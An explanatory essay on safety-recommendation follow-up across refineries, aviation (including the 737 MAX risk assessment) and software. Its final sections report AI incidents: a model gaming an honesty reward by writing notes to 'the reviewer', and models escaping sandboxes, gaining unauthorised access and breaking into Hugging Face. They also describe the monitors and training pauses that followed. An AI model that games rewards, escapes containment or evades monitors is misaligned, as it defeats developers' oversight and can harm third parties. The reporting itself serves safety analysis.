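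Managers should decide what evidence will be needed to close a recommendation when they accept it, before anyone is in a hurry to close it. Auditors often find records containing only the word "complete". They also warn against closing an item once the work is authorised, since it may still be months away. A supervisor or safety specialist can catch both faults by checking the evidence, but the paperwork can be in order even when a valve does not work.

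The register also needs a rule for overdue items. A useful rule might send the item to the unit manager on the day it becomes overdue and to the plant manager 30 days later, since another automatic e-mail to an engineer who is already too busy will achieve little. Whoever receives the item must provide the people, money or shutdown time; approve a deferral with an interim measure; or decline the recommendation on proper grounds. Escalation only helps if it reaches somebody who can approve the work, and the company specialist's warning at Richmond in 2012 did not.

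### Measuring progress

Managers with hundreds of recommendations want a few summary numbers, commonly the average age of open recommendations, the share overdue and the age of the oldest. The first two can improve while the most dangerous recommendation stays open.

Suppose a plant has 40 open recommendations on 1 March, each with a 90-day deadline. It accepted 39 of them 30 days earlier. The other, for the second valve, has been open for 1,500 days. During March, staff close the 39 newer items, all of them small, and accept 60 more. On 31 March, those 60 are 10 days old on average.

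| Measure | 1 March | 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Open items | 40 | 61 |
| Average age | 67 days | 35 days |
| Share overdue | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Age of the oldest item | 1,500 days | 1,530 days |

The average age has almost halved and the share overdue has fallen by a third, but nobody has worked on the valve. Most of the improvement comes from accepting 60 new items, which offset the old one in both figures. Average time to closure would be an even worse measure, because it counts only closed items and so excludes the valve.

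Listing the oldest items by name would reveal the valve in this example, unless the ten oldest were all faded signs and missing labels. Managers therefore also need to see the oldest item among those with the most severe consequences. Any of these measures can change how people behave once bonuses depend on it. An owner who wants a low share of overdue items can ask for later due dates, and a review team that knows the register is embarrassingly long may hold back a recommendation.

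### Aviation and software

Part 5 of the US aviation regulations (14 CFR Part 5) specifies what an airline's safety management system must include. It covers hazards and their controls rather than recommendations. An airline that finds a hazard must assess the risk, design a control, and judge before introducing it whether the remaining risk will be acceptable. It must then monitor the control and correct it if it does not work. It must keep its risk assessments for as long as the control remains relevant to its operations.

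Part 5's approach has an advantage over OSHA's, in which attention can stop once an item is closed. But unlike OSHA, Part 5 doesn't require a written schedule for each action, so an airline has more freedom to leave a hazard under assessment.

Part 5 is stricter about who is accountable for the result. Each airline must name an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations and controls the money and staff those operations need. This executive can take aircraft out of the schedule for a modification, which the maintenance engineer responsible for it cannot do. Internationally, Annex 19, the safety management standard of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), obliges governments to require safety management systems from airlines and other operators, with an accountable executive and with indicators and targets for safety performance.

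In software, recommendations usually come from a postmortem, a written review after a service fails. In *Postmortem Action Items* (2017), John Lunney, Sue Lueder and Betsy Beyer, who worked in Google's Site Reliability Engineering organisation, described how to get the resulting work done. They advise that each action should start with a verb, have a narrow scope, and make clear how to tell when it is finished. For example, they replace "Investigate monitoring for this scenario" with an action to add an alert for every case in which the service returns errors for more than 1% of requests. This is nearly the opposite of Primatech's advice, but the two apply at different stages. Google's engineers usually write actions for a team that can carry them out itself, whereas a hazard analysis team writes suggestions for managers who have yet to decide what to do.

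Google engineers record these actions as bugs in the same tracking system that holds their other work, each with an owner and a priority. Ben Treynor Sloss, the vice-president in charge of the company's operations, also required every postmortem on a failure that affected users to include at least one bug at one of the two highest priorities. He reviewed any exceptions himself, so a senior person would notice if the work was missing.

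The method transfers easily to an AI developer with a faulty training environment, because the environment is also software with an author and a bug tracker. It transfers less well to a refinery, where the person assigned to fit a valve may have to wait years for a shutdown, however keen they are, while a programmer can often fix, test and release an alert within days.

### The evidence

*Foil HAZOP Failings* (Chemical Processing, 2019), by the engineer and columnist Dirk Willard, describes a plant two years after a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a common type of process hazard analysis. Willard found that staff had not touched 90% of the items on a chlorine checklist. He reports that he reduced that share to 10% in three months.

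If the account is right, lack of capacity was not the main obstacle at that plant, because one engineer's attention got most of the list moving in an eighth of the time it had already waited. Willard says that managers lack resources and that follow-up work joins an already large backlog, but he adds two reasons that fit the case for tracking: promotions seldom depend on clearing a backlog, and safety managers do not demand meetings to review progress.

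It is still one man's recollection of his own success. He does not name the plant or say how many items were on the list, and clearing 20 outdated drawings would be a different achievement from fitting 200 valves. The 10% is the share that remained untouched, so some of the other 90% may have been only half done. Willard's time was an extra resource, so it is impossible to separate the effect of having an owner from that of having another engineer. Columns are also less likely to feature plants where someone took charge of a list and failed.

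Willard also overstates at least one point. He writes that regulators never audit progress on HAZOP items, even at sites where people have died, but OSHA had been inspecting refineries for related failings since 2007. In the first year of that programme, it issued 348 citations at 14 refineries. Those citations cover the whole process safety rule, with no separate figure for paragraph (e)(5), and each is an allegation that the employer can contest. In a letter to refinery managers, however, OSHA listed (e)(5) among the provisions that its inspectors repeatedly found violated, which supports Willard's broader complaint that follow-up is poor.

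Audit evidence has a similar gap. Chemical Processing and AIChE both report that plants often resolve recommendations late or decline them without a valid reason, but neither gives a count, so "often" could mean a tenth of recommendations or most of them. None of this evidence is a survey of how many recommendations plants finish on time, or a comparison like DuPont's between plants that adopted a method and similar plants that did not. Poor follow-up is probably common, but the evidence that a register fixes it is much weaker. The EPA's complaint about missing data applies to the case for tracking as well as to the 2024 rule.

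### When the register keeps growing

Critics of tracking point out that it doesn't give staff more time to carry out recommendations. Suppose a plant has 60 open recommendations, accepts 12 a month and completes 10. After two years it has 108 open, which would take nearly 11 months to clear even if it accepted no new ones. If updating each entry and chasing its owner takes half an hour a month, the plant spends 54 hours a month on administration, more than a full working week for one person. Some of that time probably comes from engineers who would otherwise be carrying out the recommendations.

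Assigning an owner does not solve this by itself. Richmond's reliability department already considered the inspections important but lacked the money and people to do them. If one of its engineers had been named as owner, the inspections still would not have been done, though that engineer could have been blamed and the argument about the budget might have happened earlier.

Supporters reasonably answer that managers can merge duplicates, close items that later changes have made irrelevant, and decline others with evidence. Managers can also compare the number of recommendations accepted and completed each month, and so learn within a few months if the plant has taken on more than it can do. Without a register, the same shortfall would exist but nobody would have measured it. AIChE therefore wants managers to provide money and staff as well as assign owners and set deadlines.

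Willard suggests giving the items to new engineers, who would learn the site by working through them. This could suit drawings and procedures. It is less suited to harder items because, as he writes in the same column, inexperienced engineers are rightly reluctant to change things they do not understand and often have no mentor to ask.

Even with pruning and extra staff, the plant may still have more work than it can finish. Due dates are then little help in deciding what to do first. A faded sign and a second shut-off valve can both be due on 30 September, and an engineer with time for only one may well choose the sign, because it takes ten minutes and reduces the overdue count just as much.

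## The case for ranking by risk and letting some wait

An engineer with time for only the sign or the valve has to choose between them, even if the plant has no method for choosing. A plant that accepts more recommendations than it completes will leave some undone, however good its register is. If managers do not decide which ones, staff will tend to do whatever is quickest or whatever somebody complained about last. Supporters of ranking would rather decide openly which recommendations may wait, for how long, and what will protect people in the meantime.

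Ranking also has little downside. In the earlier queue example, putting safety jobs first made routine jobs wait longer, but changing the order among the safety jobs need not delay routine work. At Richmond, the pipe was never ranked.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A team gives each hazard a level on each scale and often multiplies the two levels to get a score. The levels in this invented matrix are typical.

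| Level | Likelihood | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 10,000 years | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | £10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Once in 100 to 1,000 years | £100,000–1 million |
| 4 | Once in 10 to 100 years | £1–10 million |
| 5 | More than once in 10 years | Over £10 million |

A team can fill in a risk matrix in an afternoon without statistics, and the scores separate a likely disaster from an unlikely nuisance. They are much less reliable in the middle of the grid. For example, a £1 million loss once in 1,000 years averages £1,000 a year, and a £10 million loss once in 100 years averages £100,000 a year, yet both can score 3 × 4 = 12.

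The scores can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A £100 million fire that happens once in 1,100 years costs about £91,000 a year on average and scores 2 × 5 = 10. A £110,000 leak that happens once in 90 years costs about £1,200 a year on average but scores 4 × 3 = 12, so a plant that followed the scores would deal with the leak first. One reason is that the score multiplies levels that each represent a tenfold step. Adding the levels would match the expected loss more closely. Another is that the top severity level has no upper limit, so a £100 million fire gets the same 5 as an £11 million one.

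Scores also depend on how the team divides up the hazards. A leak from any one of the 4,600 pipe components in Richmond's crude unit would probably have scored as very unlikely. A leak from at least one of them was far more likely, and a single entry for the whole set could have scored several levels higher. Finally, the team knows what each score will lead to. If a 12 means an expensive review, people have a reason to argue that the likelihood is only a 2.

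### The "reasonably practicable" test

A ranking puts the work in order, but managers still have to decide whether an item may wait another year. A useful test comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call a risk that meets this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. Lord Justice Asquith held that the employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The employer may leave the measure out only after showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs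 the risk.

HSE has not set a ratio of cost to benefit at which a safety measure becomes grossly disproportionate, but it expects employers to accept a higher ratio where the risk is higher. It regards some risks as unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce them. It also does not accept an employer's inability to pay as a reason for not reducing a risk, so a plant that is merely short of engineers has a weak defence.

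Suppose the tank with one shut-off valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an overflow fire, which would cost £20 million including the harm to people. The expected loss is £20,000 a year. Fitting the second valve now, a year before the planned shutdown, would cost £600,000 in lost production, or 30 times the value of the extra year's protection. Most engineers would call that grossly disproportionate and let the valve wait. Lowering the maximum fill level for the year would cost £30,000 and remove nine-tenths of the risk, a benefit worth £18,000. The cost is 1.7 times the benefit, which fails an ordinary cost-benefit test but is not grossly disproportionate, so the plant should lower the level.

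Both answers depend on the estimate that the yearly chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000. If it were actually 1 in 30, the early shutdown would pay for itself.

### Risk removed per day of work

Once managers know which fixes they have to make, they can work out the best order. Suppose one team makes the fixes one at a time. Fix A takes 20 days and removes 12 units of expected loss a year, while Fix B takes 5 days and removes 6. Each hazard remains until its fix is finished, so its exposure is its loss rate multiplied by the number of days until then.

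| Order | Exposure from A's hazard | Exposure from B's hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 12 × 20 = 240 | 6 × 25 = 150 | 390 unit-days |
| B first | 12 × 25 = 300 | 6 × 5 = 30 | 330 unit-days |

The loss rates are annual, so dividing by 365 gives expected losses of about 1.07 units with A first and 0.90 with B first.

Doing B first adds less risk from waiting, although a manager who ranked by risk alone would start with A because it removes twice as much. Doing B first delays A by only 5 days, which adds 12 × 5 = 60 unit-days, while doing A first delays B by 20 days, which adds 6 × 20 = 120.

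The same comparison works for any two fixes. Call the loss rates rA and rB and the working times tA and tB. B should go first if rA × tB is less than rB × tA. Dividing both sides by tA × tB gives rA / tA < rB / tB, so the team should first do the fix that removes more risk per day of work. Here A removes 0.6 units per day and B removes 1.2. In a longer list, swapping two neighbouring fixes that are in the wrong order lowers the total loss without affecting the others, so the best order runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. Operations researchers call this Smith's rule, after Wayne Smith, who published it in 1956.

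By this rule, the engineer who replaces the faded sign before fitting the valve may be right. Replacing the sign takes ten minutes, about a fiftieth of a working day. If the valve were fix A, replacing the sign would only have to remove about 0.013 units a year to go first, and it would delay the valve by ten minutes.

### Where the rule fails

The calculation assumes a fixed list, but new recommendations keep arriving. If enough of them are quick, a slow job such as the valve may never reach the top.

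Expected loss is also a poor guide to catastrophes. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing 120,000 units averages the same as a certain loss of 12 units every year. A company can budget for a loss of 12 units, but the larger loss might kill dozens of people and close the company. Managers may reasonably address the risk of a rare disaster sooner than its ranking implies, or refuse to operate while that risk remains.

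Some fixes depend on others. If the second valve will not work until someone spends three days replacing its power supply, that job removes no risk by itself and ranks last. The team should rank the two jobs together, as a single 23-day fix that removes 12 units of risk. When two fixes instead guard against the same fire, the second removes much less risk once the first is in place, so the team needs to recalculate its ranking after each job.

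Poor estimates are the most serious weakness of ranking by risk. A and B differ by only a factor of two in risk removed per day, and an estimate of a rare accident can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At Richmond, a ranking based on the misleading thickness readings would have put the pipe low on the list. Inspecting every section would have scored even lower, since an inspection removes no risk until someone acts on what it finds. Supporters of ranking can answer that planners should use cautious figures for unmeasured hazards and give inspections a separate value, but this requires planners to suspect that their readings are misleading, which Richmond's core team did not.

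A time limit is a partial remedy, because an item that reaches its limit must be dealt with whatever its rank. Aviation has used such limits for decades, with one system for broken equipment and another for design defects.

### Three, ten or 120 days

Airliners carry duplicates of much of their equipment, so they can often fly safely with something broken. The European rule *M.A.403 Aircraft defects* requires mechanics to repair, before the next flight, any defect that seriously endangers flight safety. Authorised certifying staff normally decide which defects those are, but they do not have to when a pilot uses the minimum equipment list, an approved list of what may be out of order, under what conditions and for how long.

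| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the entry for that item specifies |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

These are consecutive calendar days, starting the day after someone records the fault. When the time runs out, the aircraft may not fly until mechanics have repaired the item. Sofema Online's *EASA Regulatory Drivers for Reliability & Defect Control* quotes official European guidance that an operator may postpone such a repair only under a procedure its authority has approved. European rules allow one extension, no longer than the original period, if events outside the operator's control prevented the repair.

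Many entries also impose interim measures. For example, an aircraft with one of its two air-conditioning units out of service may have to fly lower than usual.

These limits differ from due dates in a plant's register because manufacturers, regulators and airlines agree on them before anything breaks, when no passengers are waiting at the gate. A plant engineer usually asks for a deferral when the work is already late, and the manager who grants it often wants to keep production going.

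The system works only for failures that somebody foresaw. It relies on the design being sound and the fault being a single failed part that mechanics can replace. If the design itself is at fault, every aircraft of that type has the problem, and a permanent fix may not exist yet.

### EASA's time limits for unsafe designs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance on how long a fleet may fly with a defect of this kind. The guidance accompanies rule 21.A.3B(d)(4), which requires every airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition, to state how quickly operators must comply. EASA's *21.A.1 Scope* bases that time on the risk that builds up until the defect is corrected.

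The calculation starts from a target for large aeroplanes of no more than one catastrophe from technical causes in 10 million flight hours. EASA assigns three-quarters of that risk to the basic design and keeps one-quarter, or 1 in 40 million per flight hour, for defects that come to light later. Over a typical design life of 60,000 hours, that quarter adds up to 15 chances in 10,000. EASA assumes that an aircraft will have ten such defects in its life, so each may add 1.5 chances in 10,000. Dividing this by the defect's extra risk per flight hour gives the average time allowed to correct it.

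Suppose a defect adds a catastrophe risk of 1 in 5 million per flight hour. The time allowed is 0.00015 × 5,000,000 = 750 hours, or three months for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. The guidance gives these times:

| Extra risk of catastrophe per flight hour | Average flying time allowed | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 million | 3,750 hours | 15 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
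| 1 in 5 million | 750 hours | 3 months |
| 1 in 2 million | 300 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 hours | 3 weeks |

Two further limits apply. No ordinary flight may carry an extra risk above 1 in 500,000 per hour, however short the period, because at that level the defect is more dangerous than everything else that could destroy the aircraft put together. Above that level, EASA sees grounding as the only choice, apart perhaps from specially authorised flights to bring empty aircraft home. Because small risks add up across a large fleet, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet during the whole correction period must also not exceed 1 in 10. If 1,000 aircraft had the defect in the example, flying 750 hours each would bring that chance to about 15%, so the average flying time would have to fall to 500 hours, or two months.

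Before making these calculations, the manufacturer or airline must reduce the risk with inspections, crew drills or route restrictions. It must then use "reasonably cautious assumptions" for the remaining risk, and it may not lower the figure by averaging in aircraft known to be free of the defect. EASA also describes the result as a theoretical maximum that nobody should use to justify waiting when a quicker fix would cause little expense or disruption.

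*Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, a presentation from the Spanish quality association AEC, points out that the method assumes a constant failure rate. A crack or a corroding pipe becomes more dangerous every month, so an average rate can make the last months of the wait look safer than they are. The method also depends on judgement for the one-quarter allowance and the ten episodes, although regulators made those judgements before any particular defect was in dispute.

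A chemical plant could borrow the approach. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a fire at the tank over 30 years, which adds up to 0.003. If it reserves a quarter of that for delays in fixing defects and expects five such delays, each delay may add 0.00015. With one valve and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of fire, the risk would reach that limit in 55 days. The plant could wait a year for the shutdown only if interim measures cut the risk by at least 85%. Lowering the fill level cut it by 90%, so in this example the wait would be acceptable.

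### The 737 MAX between the crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor led its flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sequence. The two accidents killed 346 people. Between the crashes, the fleet kept flying while Boeing prepared a permanent fix, and the FAA calculated the risk of allowing those flights.

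On 7 November 2018, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an emergency directive as an interim measure. It reminded pilots how to respond if the system that trims the nose up or down ran out of control. The agency had already decided that the permanent fix would be a design change. FAA staff then prepared a risk assessment on 3 December using the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), and a review board in Seattle considered it on 11 December, according to the final report of the investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

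The assessment covered the directive without a software fix. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, or about one every two years, with over 2,900 deaths. It rested on these assumptions:

- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft.
- Only 1 in 100 pilots would fail to react properly when the software misfired.
- Each crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground.

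The FAA also expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so it was accepting about eight months of risk in a much smaller fleet, not 15 crashes.

EASA's method shows roughly how that decision looked on paper, although the FAA used its own method. Fifteen crashes across 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about 1 in 10,000 per aircraft per year. At 3,000 flight hours a year, that is about 1 in 29 million per hour, for which EASA's method would allow 17 months. This estimate is crude because it spreads the risk evenly over a fleet that would take years to reach 4,800. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the FAA's analysis put the risk above the agency's own guideline. The assumption about pilots is a larger problem, because the predicted number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of crews assumed to fail to react.

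| Crews who fail to react properly | Extra risk per flight hour | Average time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 29 million | About 17 months |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2.9 million | About 7 weeks |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 580,000 | About 10 days |

AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 of 100 crews to react successfully within 10 seconds. The FAA had little basis for that assumption. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken longer than 10 seconds and called the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but told the committee it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. Lion Air's crew had also just failed to regain control, although they had not received the November directive.

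If the estimate had been right, the chance of another crash in the 97 days after the assessment would have been about 1%, even counting all 387 aircraft in service by the end of that period. The crash that followed could have been chance, but it is more likely that the estimate was much too low. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal article, cites unofficial data from industry officials showing that the aircraft had had roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights when it was grounded. The previous 737 model had one fatal crash per 10 million flights. Two crashes are too few to establish a precise rate, but the gap is very large.

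The exposure also grew during the wait, because Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the uncorrected software between the crashes. Boeing's target date for the redesign was 12 April 2019, about a month after the second crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The FAA let the aircraft fly for three more days after that crash, until it issued a grounding order on 13 March (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2022).

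An FAA spokesperson later said that the agency had known "from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed" and that the analysis gave additional context, according to The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes*. The agency's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, agreed with committee staff that the FAA had decided the changes could wait, and said pilots are "part of the system". He also said he was unfamiliar with the details of the assessment. The committee never established which senior officials had known the assessment's result.

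Supporters of ranking can fairly say that the FAA got its figures wrong, and that EASA's demand for cautious assumptions would have produced a much shorter deadline. Opponents can reply that an organisation under pressure to keep aircraft flying will often find the optimistic figure reasonable. HSToday reports that a later review by the US transport department's inspector general found the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its usual process, but a separate review for Congress criticised that process. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes very precise probabilities that rested on subjective judgements. A figure such as 15 crashes in 30 years looks more reliable than it is, because it depends on a guess about pilots.

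Tracking would not have helped here, because the fix had an owner, a budget and a target date, and everyone involved knew about it.

A similar wait continued in 2026 for a permanent fix to the load reduction device, a 737 MAX engine part that can let smoke into the cockpit. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the inspector general asked the FAA to warn pilots of the risk and make sure airlines train them for it. He also asked the agency to track how long the fix takes to install, since every new aircraft Boeing builds adds to the work.

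### Failure rates at AI developers

To use a method like EASA's, an AI developer would need to know how often a model fails, how much people will use it before the fix, and how bad a failure could be. Unlike an aircraft regulator, the developer can log every session and run the same test thousands of times at little cost. For frequent and fairly mild failures, such as a filter missing a known type of harmful request, its estimates may well be better than the FAA's figure for pilots.

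Rare failures are harder to rule out by testing. If a model behaves properly in 10,000 independent test sessions, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million sessions a day, that could still mean 300 failures. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million sessions without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use closely. Developers also replace or retrain their models often, and results for one version may not hold for the next.

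Failure rates leave out failures that nobody has discovered. In the months before Anthropic discovered its models' unauthorised access to real systems, any failure rate it calculated would have left those incidents out.

The harm from waiting may also build up unevenly, although EASA's method and the rule of risk removed per day both depend on it building up steadily. If a training environment rewards cheating, the start of the training run matters more than how many days the recommendation to fix it has been open. A fix made the day before the run may prevent the model from learning to cheat, but one made the day after won't change the trained model.

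For severe failures, then, AI developers mostly lack the rates needed for these calculations. They could still copy the minimum equipment list, which does not require staff to calculate a risk each time something breaks. A developer might allow three days to repair a broken monitor on its internal AI agents, and require staff to switch the agents off if the repair took longer. Its experts would have to agree on this limit before the monitor broke, preferably in a week with no release due.

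## The case for stopping routine work until the fix is in place

Mechanics repair a category C fault within ten days because after that the aircraft is grounded, however minor the fault. The people who plan the flights therefore want the repair done as much as the safety staff do.

Supporters of holds want the same arrangement for other safety work. A due date makes an owner answerable for a late job, but routine work continues and its managers lose nothing by the delay. A hold stops the routine work until the job is done, which gives those managers a reason to provide the money and staff it needs, since they usually control both.

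Suppose the second shut-off valve for the tank takes six weeks to arrive, or one week for an extra £8,000. An engineer who only has a due date to meet may struggle to justify the £8,000. But if the line cannot run without the valve and each idle day costs £40,000, the five extra weeks would cost £1.4 million in lost production, and the plant manager would approve the payment at once.

A hold also shifts the burden of justification to whoever wants to skip the safety work. At Richmond, the people who wanted the pipe replaced had to make the case for it. If the refinery had barred the unit from restarting until inspectors had checked every section of the line, a manager would have had to justify skipping the inspection. Someone would still have had to impose the hold, though, and Richmond's metallurgists could only advise.

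### Start-up reviews

OSHA's process safety rule already contains a hold. A plant must complete a pre-startup safety review before it brings dangerous substances into a new facility, or into an existing one after a change large enough to alter its safety documents. The reviewers have to confirm four things:

- the construction and equipment match the design;
- safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate;
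- a new facility has had a hazard analysis, and managers have resolved or implemented its recommendations, while a modified facility has met the rules on managing change;
- everyone who will operate the process has finished training.

At the tank, this review is the last chance to notice if a mechanic has wired the new valve to the old sensor. The timing is good because the line is already down and the operations manager wants it running again.

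The hold has two weaknesses. A new plant may legally start before it has carried out every accepted recommendation, so many companies separate those they must finish before start-up from those they can finish later. The review also applies only when a plant builds or changes something. If managers never fit the second valve, they don't face a start-up review for it, and the tank can keep running with one valve.

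Staff can also miss the review by mistake. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180 while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. The refinery's procedures called for a start-up review, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the area's safety coordinator did not realise the procedure applied, so nobody did one. Operators started the unit although colleagues had reported faulty level instruments and a faulty pressure control valve.

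### Release freezes

Software teams have a version of the hold that starts automatically. A team sets a reliability target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly over any 28 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the team will tolerate, and is equivalent to about 40 minutes of complete outage. Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) includes an example policy under which a team that exceeds its budget must stop all releases, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target.

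Suppose a faulty release takes the service down for 15 minutes on day 3, and another takes it down for 30 minutes on day 12. The 45-minute total exceeds the budget, so releases stop on day 12. They can resume on day 31, when the first outage drops out of the 28-day window. From day 3, when more than a third of the budget has been used, a product manager with a launch planned for day 20 has some reason to care whether the next release is tested properly, and by day 12 that reason is strong.

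In this example the freeze ends because time has passed, even if the team has fixed nothing. A separate rule in Google's policy requires a postmortem, with at least one highest-priority action, after any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. The team must also work on reliability if its own bug or procedural mistake caused the overspend. The policy lists exceptions in advance. For example, a team may continue working on new features if a company-wide network fault used up the budget.

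The method depends on failures that are frequent enough to count. A service that handles millions of requests a day produces some errors every hour. A tank that has never overflowed still has its whole budget, even if its first overflow will cause a fire. A plant therefore needs a different trigger for stopping routine work, such as a missed test or a broken alarm.

### Reserved time

A milder approach is to reserve part of a team's capacity for safety work, however much other work is waiting. Similarly, Google has long capped its reliability engineers' operational work at half their time, to leave the other half for engineering that prevents future problems.

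Suppose the maintenance team in the queue example, which receives 0.10 safety jobs a day, reserves 12% of its capacity for them and uses the other 88% for routine jobs. Each part then behaves like a separate small team, with an average wait of r / (c − a), where a is the number of jobs arriving each day, c is the number it can complete each day, and r is a / c. For safety jobs, a is 0.10 and c is 0.12, so the average wait is 0.833 / 0.02, or about 42 days.

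| Routine jobs per day | Safety wait, routine first | Safety wait, 12% reserved | Routine wait, 12% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 13 days | 42 days | 4 days |
| 0.85 | 127 days | 42 days | 32 days |
| 0.90 | Grows without limit | 42 days | Grows without limit |

When part of the team is reserved for safety jobs, those jobs wait 42 days however much routine work arrives. If the plant takes on too much, the routine jobs back up, and people complain about those. But a rigid reservation wastes time, because the reserved mechanics stand idle whenever there is no safety job. At 0.85 routine jobs a day, both kinds of job would wait only 19 days if the team took them in order of arrival. Letting the reserved mechanics do routine jobs when they are idle recovers much of the loss, provided they return to safety work when a safety job comes in.

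### Anthropic's freeze and reassignment

A company can also temporarily move people from routine work to safety work, which increases the capacity for safety work instead of dividing existing capacity differently. Anthropic did this in spring 2026, around the time it froze changes to its training environments.

Anthropic attributes the freeze to a shortage of checking capacity. Staff were building environments faster than ever, and although automated review flagged suspect ones, a person had to judge each flag. Faults began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them. One fault had already disrupted training in February, when a model started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and added many caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier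 copy of the model. They also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it may teach a model to hide what it is really doing.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group of engineers rebuilt the software that runs them and wrote a specification that every environment and reward now has to meet. The company asked the owners of the environments to spend the month testing and repairing them. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could cheat. They reinstated these environments only once they were fixed, and every repaired environment had to pass a rebuilt review before entering another training run.

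A register alone would not have been enough, because each new environment could add to the list. The freeze gave the owners time to make repairs and kept the list from growing while they worked.

The reassignment was a separate effort that the security team led from early April, with authority to override other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic dates the engineers' move to the spring, before it had discovered that year's incidents, although ITPro's report placed the move after them. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the models' internal settings and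 to customer data, and it made the company's computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default.

All of this comes from Anthropic itself, which does not say how many environments the 10% represents, how serious their faults were or what the exit criteria required. The company also admits that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags and that flawed environments still slip through.

The larger gap was that the security work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. All three cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic reported in July happened in a third-party environment. Meeting every exit criterion would not have closed this gap if none of the criteria covered evaluations.

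Anthropic then also stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until it had added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape the test environment. It now expects outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most had restarted by 31 August, but some stayed off until someone could review them by hand.

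### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI used holds at least three times between the spring and autumn of 2026. The first paused the long-horizon model that had escaped its sandbox. By 20 July, several weeks after staff restored limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards. The safeguards were deliberately strict at first, and the company has since been adjusting them to interrupt users less often.

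A larger hold followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold pending evidence from smaller runs. That run began on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

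Such a pause also stops safety research, because much of it uses the same models and computers. OpenAI therefore moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitored.

OpenAI also wrote a rule for smaller stops. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The teams are therefore expected to stop when they are unsure, whereas the planners at Richmond left the pipe in service unless somebody could prove it was thin.

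The third hold began on 20 September, when a model in training found a configuration error that gave it limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research systems. They exploited previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration to escape sandboxes and reach the internet, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

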